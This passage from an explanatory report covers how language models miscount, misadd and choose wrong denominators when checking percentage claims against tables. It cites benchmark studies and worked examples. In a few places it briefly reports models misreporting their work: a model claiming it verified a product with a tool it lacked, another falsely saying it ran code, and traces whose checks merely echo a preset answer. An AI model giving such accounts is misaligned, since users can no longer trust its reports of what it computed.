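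The difference probably comes from what the models were counting. If every item is the letter "a", a note such as "40 so far" doesn't show where the model is in the sequence. If the items are different words, the model can write each one next to its number and find its place again. Dai and Fan tested this explanation by giving three models tasks in which every step was distinguishable, such as adding a list of changes to a starting value. The models could follow about 276 or more changes, even though one of them had a counting capacity of only 89.

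Rows in the table of runs have run numbers, so they are more like distinguishable steps than identical letters. A checker could write "run 1, passed, total 1" for the first of A's passes, and so on. This should help it keep its place, and a reader could check the list. Removing the run numbers to save space would make the rows harder to tell apart, much like the cycling results that Qwen3-8B kept miscounting in the tests of misread tables.

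Written reasoning doesn't always contain real counting. Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from the visible work. Some models gave a number first and then wrote checks that agreed with it. Others copied the sequence and counted the copy, which could run past the end of the original or stop at a round number. One model counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual list.

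Older models show similar problems. In Ait Hou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned before answering but was right on only 45% of the common-word lists, and it still did worse on the longer odd-length ones. Yehudai and colleagues found that Gemma 2, when told to work step by step, added items that weren't in the sequence or falsely reported running code. Asking a model to reason therefore doesn't require it to list every item.

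### Counting in chunks

Another approach is to divide a long list into parts, count each part and add the results. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, tested this on lists of repeated items in which every item had to be counted. They separated the parts with vertical bars and kept each one small enough for the model to count reliably. The model then wrote a line such as "part 1: 4, part 2: 2, part 3: 3" before giving the total of 9.

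The researchers tested chunks and written steps both separately and together. The table gives the share of exactly correct totals.

| Model and list length | Plain list, immediate answer | Plain list, written steps | Chunks, immediate answer | Chunks, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 21–30 items | 13% | 11% | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, 21–30 items | 49% | 34% | 5% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 21–30 items | 70% | 50% | 5% | 85% |
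| GPT-4o, 91–100 items | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

Most of the models improved only when the list was divided and they also wrote down the partial counts. Dividing the list without writing down the partial counts often made the answer worse, perhaps because the model then had to find several counts and add them in one pass. Either change alone helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal, however.

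Experiments on Qwen2.5 7B show how splitting a list into chunks and writing down each chunk's count works. The count for each chunk builds up at the chunk's last item and the comma before it, and the model attends mainly to those two tokens when it writes the chunk's number. When it writes the total, it attends mostly to the partial counts it has just written instead of the original list. Writing the partial counts down lets the model start a small new count for each chunk without losing the earlier ones.

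Models still make many errors when they count in chunks. On lists of 41 to 50 items, accuracy with chunks and written steps was 24% for Qwen2.5 7B, 26% for Llama 3 8B and 50% for Gemma 3 27B. Small error rates also add up over many chunks. If a model counted each chunk correctly 98% of the time and the errors were independent, it would count ten chunks without a mistake only 82% of the time.

Software could divide the table of 24 runs into four blocks of six rows. If A had 3, 2, 1 and 3 passes in those blocks, the model would write the four counts and add them to get 9. This is harder than the experiment's task because the model would have to leave out B's runs and A's other outcomes in every block.

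### Counting only the rows that qualify

One item that doesn't belong can cause an error. Venkatesh replaced the fifth of ten apples with a banana and asked five models how many times "apple" appeared. All five gave the wrong answer, including the two that had counted ten apples correctly.

| Model | Answer for ten apples | Answer for nine apples and a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 |
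| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 8 |

Qwen2.5-3B answered as if it had counted the banana as an apple. A checker makes the same kind of mistake if it counts one of B's passed runs towards A's total and gets 10 passes instead of 9. The two larger Qwen models accounted for a single banana only when it was near the end of the list. These lists used spaces as separators. With commas instead, Llama-3.2-3B gave the right answer in both cases.

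The order of the items may also matter. In their work on internal counters, Hasani and colleagues found that models keep a separate count for each type of item when items are grouped by type. But the count can restart when a type reappears after other items. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count at the last apple was 4, not 6. When only one item separated the groups, the count continued normally.

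If the table alternates between blocks of A's and B's runs, a model that answers immediately could therefore leave some of A's earlier runs out of its count. Sorting the rows by agent and outcome might help, but the study didn't test this. Putting the claim before the table might also help, because the model could then count the relevant rows as it reads them. The internal counts for separate types were somewhat clearer when the question came first.

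Dai and Fan measured how much worse their six open-weight models counted when they had to select which items to count. They mixed the target items with other items and asked for the number of targets. Accuracy was between 10% and 48% when the models answered immediately, even though the same models could count far more items when the items were identical. A model that can count 50 identical letters may therefore not reliably find and count 9 passed runs among 24 rows.

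An earlier version of Dai and Fan's Stanford paper, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, covered 126 model variants and included a task closer to an audit. Each record contained a key, a nested path and some distracting text, and the model had to count the records whose key matched the innermost part of their path. The best model remained stable up to 416 matches.

That figure overstates how well models can check exact claims, because "stable" in this test meant an average error below 5% of the list length. With 416 matches, a model could be wrong by about 20 records on average and still meet the standard. With 12 matches, the standard allows an average error of up to 0.6, so a model could be off by one in more than half of its counts.

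## Errors in sums, differences and divisions

Once a checker has the right counts, it needs only three operations to check the claim about agent A: 9 ÷ 12, 6 ÷ 10 and 75 − 60. Other claims require more operations. For example, if the table also gave the cost of each run, checking the total cost of A's runs would mean adding 14 numbers.

A model can add correctly and still get a wrong total if it adds the wrong values. In *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark that presents tables in several formats, wrong sums and counts were typically off by a small amount because the model skipped rows or counted them twice. If a total is 7 too low, the model may have left out a 7 or added incorrectly, and only a written list of the values it used would show which.

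### Carries and misaligned digits

Models also make mistakes when adding long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

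One addition error is misalignment, where the model shifts one of the numbers by a few places. It might add 4,120 and 356 as if the second were 3,560, and get 7,680 instead of 4,476. The other is a carrying error in a column that adds up to exactly 9 or 10. In 26 + 13, the ones column adds up to 9, and a model that wrongly carries a 1 gets 49. In 26 + 14, it adds up to 10, and a model that forgets to carry the 1 gets 30.

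Borderline columns, where two digits add up to 9, are hard partly because models write numbers from left to right, while carries travel from right to left. Such a column produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right, which the model hasn't written yet. The small models in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) got 96.8% to 100% of sums right when carries ran through the whole number. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums that looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but didn't.

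Bie and colleagues also proposed a simple model of the carrying errors, in which a language model gets each borderline carry wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct sum with n borderline carries is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a sum with 15 borderline carries is correct 86% of the time.

To test this, the researchers took problems with exactly 15 borderline carries and set p for each model to match its error rate on them. They then checked whether the position of the first mistake matched what a constant p would predict. The match was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

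Little of this matters for a table of 24 runs. About one column in five is borderline, so adding two three-digit numbers involves an average of 0.6 borderline carries, and with p at 1% the sum would be right more than 99% of the time. Short numbers also consist only of the right-hand digits, where the models were more accurate. As for misalignment, GPT-5 splits numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so any count in the table fits into a single token. Its accuracy on long numbers was higher when their length was a multiple of three, which suggests that leftover tokens of one or two digits make alignment harder. Bie and colleagues mention occasional failures with two- and three-digit numbers, but their test for misalignment requires six matching digits, so it can't detect misalignment in shorter numbers.

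Company reports are more prone to carry errors. The recycled water total in the mining company's report is the sum of seven yearly figures of about six digits each. Adding them one at a time involves roughly seven borderline carries, so a model with p at 1% would get the total wrong about 7% of the time.

### Subtraction and division

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports that models subtracting a larger number from a smaller one often get the size of the result right but leave out the minus sign. A model that calculates B's pass rate minus A's as 15 instead of −15 will wrongly conclude that B has the higher pass rate.

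Ni calls division the hardest of the four basic operations because it requires repeated estimating and multiplying. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) shows how much that difficulty depends on written reasoning. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for three of its models.

| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Division | Mean of several numbers |
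|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 6.6% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 74.6% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 92.4% | 54.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 21.8% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0% | 48.0% | 67.6% |

"Correct" here means that the first 15 significant digits all match. For 9 ÷ 14, a model would have to write 0.642857142857143, but a checker needs only the first two or three digits to see that the rate isn't 75%. The division scores therefore greatly understate how often these models could check a percentage.

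### Rounding slips and wrong formulas

*The ORCA Benchmark Evaluates How Well AIs Deal with Everyday Math*, from the website Omni Calculator, covers calculations people do at home, such as loan interest, recipe conversions and running fitness. In 2025, Omni Calculator staff put 500 questions to the free versions of five chatbots and compared each first answer with the result from the site's own calculators. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%.

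Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and calculation for 33%. In a typical rounding error, Grok 4 cut off digits partway through a fitness formula and got 47.89 instead of 47.86. Calculation errors could be much larger. ChatGPT-5 gave the odds of matching five of six lottery balls as 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521.

Of the chatbots' errors, 14% came from a wrong method or formula and 12% from a wrong assumption. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, used a hexagon formula to calculate the area of a six-pointed star and got 21.65 square centimetres instead of 129.9. Better arithmetic wouldn't have fixed this error, just as dividing 9 by 24 correctly doesn't give A's pass rate.

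The rounding share partly reflects strict marking. Grok 4's fitness figure was off by less than 0.1%, which many claim checks would tolerate. Rounding too early can still matter when a later step uses the result. If all runs count, A's rate of 9/14 is 7.1% higher in relative terms than B's 6/10, but a checker that first rounds A's rate to 64% gets 6.7%.

### Leading models in late 2026

The newest models make far fewer mistakes with numbers of ordinary length, even without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 immediately gave the correct answer to 98.5% of four-digit multiplications. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, repeated seven multiplications five times each, the hardest with two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but in the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok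 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The test doesn't separate immediate answers from reasoned ones.

Written reasoning still greatly improves accuracy on unusually long numbers. Ni tested Gemini 3 on basic numerical tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and format conversion. On numbers longer than the usual range, accuracy rose from 63.4% with minimal thinking to 85.0% with high thinking. Within the usual range it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, and high thinking used about 21 times as many tokens. For a division like 9 ÷ 12, more thinking may therefore use more tokens without making the answer more reliable.

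Some recent results are worse. On the arithmetic questions of another test, NumericBench, Ni reports scores of 84.2% for GPT-5.4, 71.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and about 77% for Gemini 3 at both settings. A model that multiplies accurately may also be unable to add a column of 50 values in a single pass.

### Confidence and wrong conclusions

The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether the sum is right. Omni Calculator found that chatbots seldom expressed doubt and often gave detailed explanations that ended in a wrong number. The company has a commercial interest in this finding because it offers an alternative to chatbots for calculations, but others have seen similar behaviour. In sanand0's test, DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had confirmed the result of a multiplication with a "reliable computational tool" that it didn't have.

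A model can also calculate correctly and then fail to use the result. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems in October 2026, some of them physically impossible because a beam would collapse or a spinning disk would burst. When asked separately for the limit, every model had a median error of at most 0.014%. Yet Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams. In one case, where the load was 30% above the collapse limit, it wrote that the load was over the limit but still labelled the problem "solved".

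The same mistake in a claim check would be to calculate 64.3% and then mark "75%" as supported. Asking for the comparison separately may help. When Yang and Wang asked only whether new designs were feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and no valid ones. It had accepted some of those impossible designs when asked for a full answer. The newer Opus 5.5 made neither kind of mistake in the main tests, even without the separate question.

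### How many table errors are arithmetic?

Several teams have sorted wrong answers by cause. Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *TaTToo*, had experts classify 500 wrong answers to table questions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Miscalculation caused 11.2%, compared with 15.0% for mismatched units and 14.8% for wrongly selected rows. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), 7 of GPT-OSS-120B's 50 wrong answers about credit card agreements were calculation errors, including miscounts of the days between two dates. Another 35 came from applying the wrong formula or rule. *FinMMDocR* (2025), which uses illustrated financial documents, attributes 5 of 100 errors to computation.

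*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that studied misread tables) reports the lowest share of failures caused by calculation errors. AI agents had to find company and economic data online and calculate financial indicators, with Python available. Of 300 failures, 2.7% began with a calculation error and 87.7% with wrong or missing data. When the researchers supplied the formula and data, accuracy on company and economic indicators generally exceeded 80% and often approached 100%, but indicators based on price histories remained difficult.

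| Study | Task | Share of errors due to arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| *FinDeepIndicator* | Financial indicators, with Python | 2.7% |
| *FinMMDocR* | Illustrated financial documents | 5% |
| Zou and colleagues | Table questions | 11.2% |
| *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* | Credit card agreements | 14% |
| Omni Calculator | Everyday calculations | 33%, plus 35% rounding |

Omni Calculator's share is much higher because its questions already contain the numbers, which leaves little to look up or misread. The *FinDeepIndicator* figure is probably too low for a checker without tools, since the agents could calculate in Python and the researchers recorded only the first error in each failure. If an agent fetched the wrong number and then divided wrongly, the researchers counted only the data error.

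*MERIT* (2026) gives some reason not to dismiss errors that models make after finding the right evidence. When the small vision model Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about images of tables, it had the right evidence in 199 of its 405 errors (49%). Those 199 include wrong comparisons and inferences as well as wrong calculations, so 49% is only an upper limit on the share of errors caused by arithmetic.

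The labels also depend on which judge assigns them. In the auditing contest that Beskorovainyi analysed, the organisers twice scored one simple program's answers to 680 cases. A rule-based judge recorded 74 wrongly extracted figures and 390 calculation errors, while a language model judge recorded 27 wrongly extracted figures and 427 calculation errors. The judges checked the calculation only after accepting the extracted figure, so a more lenient reading of that figure could turn an extraction error into a calculation error.

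Arithmetic seems to cause roughly 3% to 14% of wrong answers to questions about tables and financial documents. Misreading is often more common. Among the small models that Yang and colleagues tested on Wikipedia tables, 16% to 73% of wrong answers contained a misread or omitted value, though the misreading or omission wasn't always the cause of the mistake.

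## Dividing by the wrong group

Even a checker that counts and divides correctly can choose the wrong denominator. In the table of test runs, agent A's 9 passes could be divided by the size of any of four groups.

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 ÷ 12 (A's runs with a result) | 75% | When a run of A produces a result, how often is it a pass? |
| 9 ÷ 14 (all of A's runs) | 64.3% | When someone starts a run of A, how often does it pass? |
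| 9 ÷ 24 (all runs of both agents) | 37.5% | What share of all the runs were passes by A? |
| 9 ÷ 15 (all passes of both agents) | 60% | What share of all the passes came from A? |

A denominator error often produces a plausible figure because the result is a correct percentage for a different question. A's share of the passes, 60%, happens to equal B's pass rate, so a checker that mistakenly computed that share instead of A's pass rate could conclude that the two agents did equally well.

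### Missing results

A person or model running the check may report 75% or 64.3% without thinking about the choice, because the program has a default way of handling blank outcomes. Sometimes neither rate is right, because another column shows what the missing value should be. If one of the blank runs were marked "wrong answer" in a notes column, it would count as a failure, and A would have passed 9 of the 13 runs with a known outcome, or 69.2%.

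*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle missing values and other flaws in tables. Data experts wrote 53 questions about real data sets, along with programs that damaged the tables. The damage affected at most 10% of the rows, but a model that ignored it could not get the right answer. The prompt warned the models about all five kinds of flaw. The table gives the results for o4-mini, which did best on undamaged tables.

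| Table | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 83.0% | 100% |
| Missing values | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| Invalid values, such as −1 or 9999 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| Implausible extremes | 56.2% | 83.3% |
| Inconsistent formats | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Contradictory entries | 32.1% | 41.1% |

Code raised accuracy by 17 points on undamaged tables but by less than 2 on tables with missing values, where the model still had to decide how to handle the gaps.

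The introduction to *RADAR* gives the drop for o4-mini with code as 59%, without specifying the kind of flaw. That figure matches only the drop on tables with contradictory entries. The average score across the five kinds of flaw was about 62%, a drop of 38 points.

Models seem to find it easier to drop rows than to repair them. With code, o4-mini was right 67.6% of the time when it should have dropped a row, but only 44.8% of the time when it had to work out a value from other cells. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.7% and 31.4%, though the gaps were much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Gu and colleagues saw models apply generic routines, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without necessarily identifying the problem. On the table of runs, that routine gives 9/12 even if the testers meant to count unfinished runs as failures.

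These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Smaller tables might not help much, since in a separate test with four models, scores with code stayed fairly stable between tables of 2,000 and 16,000 tokens.

### Lost conditions and reversed rates

To check A's pass rate, a model has to apply the condition "agent A" both when it counts the passes and when it counts the runs. If it omits the condition only from the denominator, it gets 9/24, or 37.5%. If it omits the condition from both counts, it gets 15/22, or 68.2%, which is the pass rate of the two agents together among runs with a result. The second error is harder to notice because 68.2% is a correct pass rate for a different group and is not far from 75%.

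A reversed rate swaps the condition and the property. "75% of A's runs passed" is about A's runs, while "60% of the passes were A's" is about the passes. The two rates have the same numerator and differ by a simple factor:

A's share of the passes = A's pass rate × (A's runs ÷ all passes) = 75% × 12/15 = 60%

A's pass rate equals its share of all passes only if A has as many runs as the table has passes. That share also depends on how often the testers ran each agent. If they had run A three times as often with the same success rate, it would still have passed 75% of its runs (27 of 36), but its share of the passes would have risen from 60% to 81.8% (27 of 33).

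People make this mistake too. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026), a theoretical paper on human judgment, cites the "inverse fallacy" in medicine, in which doctors confuse the chance that someone with a disease tests positive with the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a test is positive for 9 of them and for 99 of the 990 healthy people. The test detects 90% of the people with the disease, but only 9 of the 108 people who test positive, or 8.3%, have it.

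People's judgments may also fall between the two rates. Shavit describes the dual-factor heuristic, which, in an earlier comparison, outperformed 40 other models of how people judge whether two things go together. It multiplies the two rates and takes the square root. For A and passing, this gives √(0.75 × 0.60), or 67.1%, which is between A's pass rate and its share of the passes.

Shavit also points out that the reversed rate is correct when the question is about that rate. "Most of the passes came from A" is a claim about the 15 passes, so a checker would be wrong to divide by A's runs. The paper is about people, so it doesn't show how often language models reverse a rate.

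### Outdated filters

The right group can change during a long analysis. An analyst might ask an AI agent to leave out runs without a result, then decide ten requests later to count them as failures. If the agent keeps the old filter, it will report 75% instead of 64.3%. A temporary change can also last too long. After answering "What would A's rate be without its first four runs?", the agent might keep leaving those runs out instead of going back to the full table.

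*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 long analyses containing 2,225 requests. The analyses were based on notebooks from Kaggle, a website where people share data and analyses. Later requests depended on filters, definitions and results from earlier ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.45%. Accuracy fell by almost 47 points between the first and last tenths of an analysis. The agents did best when setting up an analysis, worse when updating it, worse still when handling temporary changes, and worst when returning to an earlier version.

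Errors specific to long analyses accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's, with the other models in between. Xu and colleagues divide these errors into three types:

- **Context memory errors:** the agent fails to recall or use earlier information.
- **State management errors:** the agent selects, updates or restores the wrong version of the analysis.
- **Cascade errors:** the agent handles the current request correctly but relies on an earlier wrong result.

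Using an outdated filter is a state management error. That category also includes outdated definitions and intermediate results, so its frequency doesn't show how often denominator errors occur. Cascade errors were the most common type, which suggests that a wrong group chosen early can affect many later percentages.

The researchers also tried clearing the agent's code environment once mid-analysis, so that it had to rebuild its data from the conversation. This helped slightly when the agent had been doing poorly or moderately well, but substantially hurt its performance when it had been doing well. Checking each claim in a new session would similarly remove leftover filters, but it could also remove a filter the checker needs, such as an agreement to exclude unfinished runs, unless the instructions repeat it.

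### Totals rows and repeated attempts

Counting rows gives the wrong denominator when a row doesn't stand for one separate case. If the spreadsheet of 24 runs ends with a row labelled "Total", counting the rows gives 25, and A's passes appear to make up 36% of all runs instead of 37.5%.

The error is larger when a checker adds up figures that already include a total. A summary of the runs might list 14 for A, 10 for B and 24 for both. Adding all three gives 48, so A's share of the runs comes out as 29.2% instead of 58.3%. The overall pass rate stays correct because the passes also double, from 15 to 30, and 30/48 and 15/24 are both 62.5%. A person who spot-checked only the overall pass rate would miss the error.

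*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of double counting in a test on government data. Some tables gave population counts for "male", "female" and "total", and models often failed to filter out the overlap. In a town with 480 men and 520 women, adding all three rows gives 2,000 people and makes the share of women 26% instead of 52%.

The researchers classify this as a condition filter error, which means failing to apply a condition that the question leaves unstated. Such errors made up 32.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers, more than any other category. The researchers give no separate figure for double counting. Because the model got about half of the individual questions wrong, condition filter errors affected roughly 16% of all questions.

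In these tests the model wrote Python code after seeing a summary of each table that listed the distinct values in each category column. Adding the summary raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 31.0% to 36.0%, whereas showing it up to 200 rows instead of 10, along with column information, lowered accuracy to 27.5%. The condition filter errors occurred even with the summary, which should make a value such as "total" easy to see, so seeing the label is apparently not always enough to prevent them. The tables averaged about 210,000 rows, and a totals row is much easier to spot in a table with 24 rows.

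Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose A's 12 runs with a result were two attempts at each of six tasks. The same 9 passes could be spread over the tasks in two ways.

| | Three tasks passed twice, three passed once | Four tasks passed twice, one passed once, one never |
|---|---|---|
| Runs passed | 9/12 = 75% | 9/12 = 75% |
| Tasks passed at least once | 6/6 = 100% | 5/6 = 83.3% |
| Tasks passed both times | 3/6 = 50% | 4/6 = 66.7% |

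"A solved 75% of the tasks" is wrong under either definition of "solved". Medical data has the same problem when each row is a visit and some patients have several. If the claim is about patients, counting visits gives extra weight to the people who came most often.

The unit being counted can change which model ranks first. Hasegawa and colleagues' 211 question sets contain 414 individual questions. With the researchers' full setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash got every question right in 39.3% of the sets, compared with 38.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Claude answered 53.4% of the individual questions correctly, compared with 50.2% for Gemini.

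Xu and colleagues' scores depend on a similar choice. They calculated the share of correct answers in each analysis and then averaged those shares, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 48.45% is not the share of the 2,225 requests that it answered correctly. A model that answered all 10 requests correctly in one analysis and 10 of 40 in another would score 62.5%, although it answered only 40% of the 50 requests correctly.

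### The base of a relative change

A's rate of 75% is 25% higher than B's rate of 60%, but B's is only 20% lower than A's, because the 15-point difference is divided by 60 in the first comparison and by 75 in the second. Saying that B's rate is 25% lower than A's uses the wrong base, since 25% less than 75% is 56.25%. In comparisons like these, the base is the value after "than".

The gap between the two figures grows as the smaller value shrinks. Going from 10% to 25% is also a rise of 15 points, but it is a 150% increase, and going back is a 60% decrease.

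In *RADAR*, code seems to make o4-mini less robust to contradictory entries if the drop in score is measured in points, but more robust if the drop is measured relative to the starting score. With code, the score fell from 100% to 41.1%, a drop of 58.9 points, or 58.9% of the starting score. Without code, it fell from 83.0% to 32.1%, a drop of 50.9 points, or 61.3% of the starting score.

### What the "hallucination rate" divides by

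Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and publishes a widely quoted "hallucination rate" for each. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. If the denominator is missing, readers can easily mistake the 59% for the share of Astra's answers that were wrong.

The denominator is actually the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The company's own definition, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is:

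hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate is meant to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, distinguishes it from accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

The results for Claude Fable 5.1 show why the denominator matters. At its highest effort setting, it answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. It answered the remaining 10% partially or not at all. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 questions, so about 660 answers were wrong.

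| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of all the questions did it get wrong? | 660/3,000 | 22% |
| When it gave an answer, how often was it wrong? | 660/2,700 | 24% |
| When it didn't answer correctly, how often was it wrong rather than partial or silent? | 660/960 | 69% |

The second calculation treats the 300 partial or missing answers as unanswered. All the counts are approximate because the published scores are rounded. Only the 69% is a hallucination rate by the company's definition, but the 24% is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

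A model's hallucination rate can rise even if the model makes no more mistakes, because the denominator includes only the questions it got wrong or declined. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If a newer version correctly answers 30 of the 40 declined questions and nothing else changes, the rate becomes 10/20, or 50%.

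Published descriptions of the hallucination rate have given the wrong denominator. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". It also states that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. By that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total.

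A reader can find the right denominator from the net score in the same article. The model failed to answer 46% of questions correctly. If it gave wrong answers to 88% of those, it was wrong on 40.5% of all questions. Subtracting this from 54% gives 13.5, close to the published net score of 13. The article's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, 43% and 58%, add up to only 101%, which a reader might put down to rounding. The net score still helps, because the company's definition gives 9.9 and the published score is 10.

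The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts". Taken literally, that share would be 100% for every model, so the description makes sense only if declining to answer counts as an incorrect attempt.

Changes in the rate are even harder to interpret. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra hallucinated "half as much" as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the rate had fallen from 92% to 51%. That is a drop of 41 points, or 45% in relative terms. But accuracy had also risen by 4 points, which reduced the denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly. If accuracy rose from 50% to 54%, for example, wrong answers fell from 46% to 23.5% of all questions, a drop of 49%. "Half as much" therefore describes the change in the number of wrong answers better than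 the change in the hallucination rate.

### Errors and legitimate choices

Two people can use different denominators without either making a mistake. Suppose doctors assign 100 patients to a treatment. Eighty complete it, and 48 of them recover. None of the 20 who drop out recover. The recovery rate is 60% among those who completed the treatment and 48% among everyone assigned to it. Medical researchers call an analysis that keeps all patients in their assigned groups "intention-to-treat".

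The 48% rate covers everyone who was offered the treatment, including those who couldn't tolerate it. The 60% rate covers only those who finished it, which can make the treatment look better than it is if the sickest patients were the ones who left. A report can use either rate if it identifies the group, but a checker makes an error by using one group to check a claim about the other.

Dividing by 12 or 14 for agent A is the same kind of choice, but dividing by 24 is an error because no reasonable reading of "A passed 75% of its runs" includes B's runs.

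"Not decidable" is the right verdict when the wording and documentation allow more than one reasonable group as the denominator and those groups lead to different verdicts. If every reasonable group leads to the same verdict, the checker can give that verdict without settling which group the writer meant.

| Claim | With 12 runs | With 14 runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passed 75% of its runs | 75%, agrees | 64.3%, disagrees | Not decidable |
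| A passed a larger share of its runs than B | 75% against 60%, agrees | 64.3% against 60%, agrees | Supported |
| A passed more than 80% of its runs | 75%, disagrees | 64.3%, disagrees | Refuted |
| A passed 75% of its runs that produced a result | 75%, agrees | Not relevant | Supported |

A claim can also be about what would have happened if every run had finished. The table doesn't contain the two missing outcomes, but it does limit what A's rate could have been. If both runs had failed, the rate would have been 9/14, or 64.3%, and if both had passed, it would have been 11/14, or 78.6%. A checker can therefore support the claim that A would still have beaten B's 60%, but it can't confirm that A's rate would have been exactly 75%.

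The three benchmarks barely test how well models make this judgment, because their designers avoided questions with several defensible answers. Gu and colleagues left out cases with more than one plausible way to correct the table. Hasegawa and colleagues' annotators removed questions that were too ambiguous to have a definite answer, and Xu and colleagues discarded tasks whose ambiguity they couldn't resolve. A model could score perfectly on all three and still divide by 12 without mentioning that 14 was possible.

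A checker also needs to decide which groups are reasonable before it calculates anything. If it tries one denominator after another until the result matches the claim, it will accept false claims. For example, it would mark the false claim "A passed 60% of its runs" as supported because 9/15 is 60%, even though 15 is the total number of passes by both agents.

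## How a wrong count or denominator becomes a wrong verdict

A wrong count or denominator can leave the verdict on a claim unchanged, depending on how far it moves the result and whether the claim was true. The examples below again assume that A's pass rate covers only runs with a result, so 75% is correct unless stated otherwise.

### How far one slip moves a rate

Take a rate k/n, with numerator k and denominator n. If the checker counts e records too many in the numerator, the rate changes by

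(k + e)/n − k/n = e/n

If it counts d records too many in the denominator, the rate changes by

k/(n + d) − k/n = −kd/(n(n + d))

Agent A passed 9 of 12 runs (k = 9, n = 12), so the claim of 75% is correct. Counting one extra pass raises the rate by 1/12, or 8.3 points, to 83.3%. Counting one extra run lowers it by 9/(12 × 13), or 5.8 points, to 69.2%. If the checker adds the same passed run to both counts, the errors partly cancel and the rate is 10/13, or 76.9%. With a tolerance of half a point, any of these errors would lead the checker to reject the claim.

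The effect of one slip shrinks as the group grows. The table shows it for groups with a true rate of 75%.

| Records in the group | One too many in the numerator | One too many in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | +8.3 points | −5.8 points |
| 24 | +4.2 points | −3.0 points |
| 100 | +1.0 point | −0.7 points |
| 200 | +0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| 1,000 | +0.1 points | −0.1 points |

One miscounted pass changes the pass rate by at most half a percentage point only when the group has at least about 200 records. With 1,000 records, a checker could miss four passes and still confirm the 75%.

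Dividing by the wrong group distorts a percentage just as much in a large table as in a small one. If the testers had run A 100 times as often, with the same share of blank outcomes, dividing by all the runs would give 900/1,400, still 64.3% instead of 75%.

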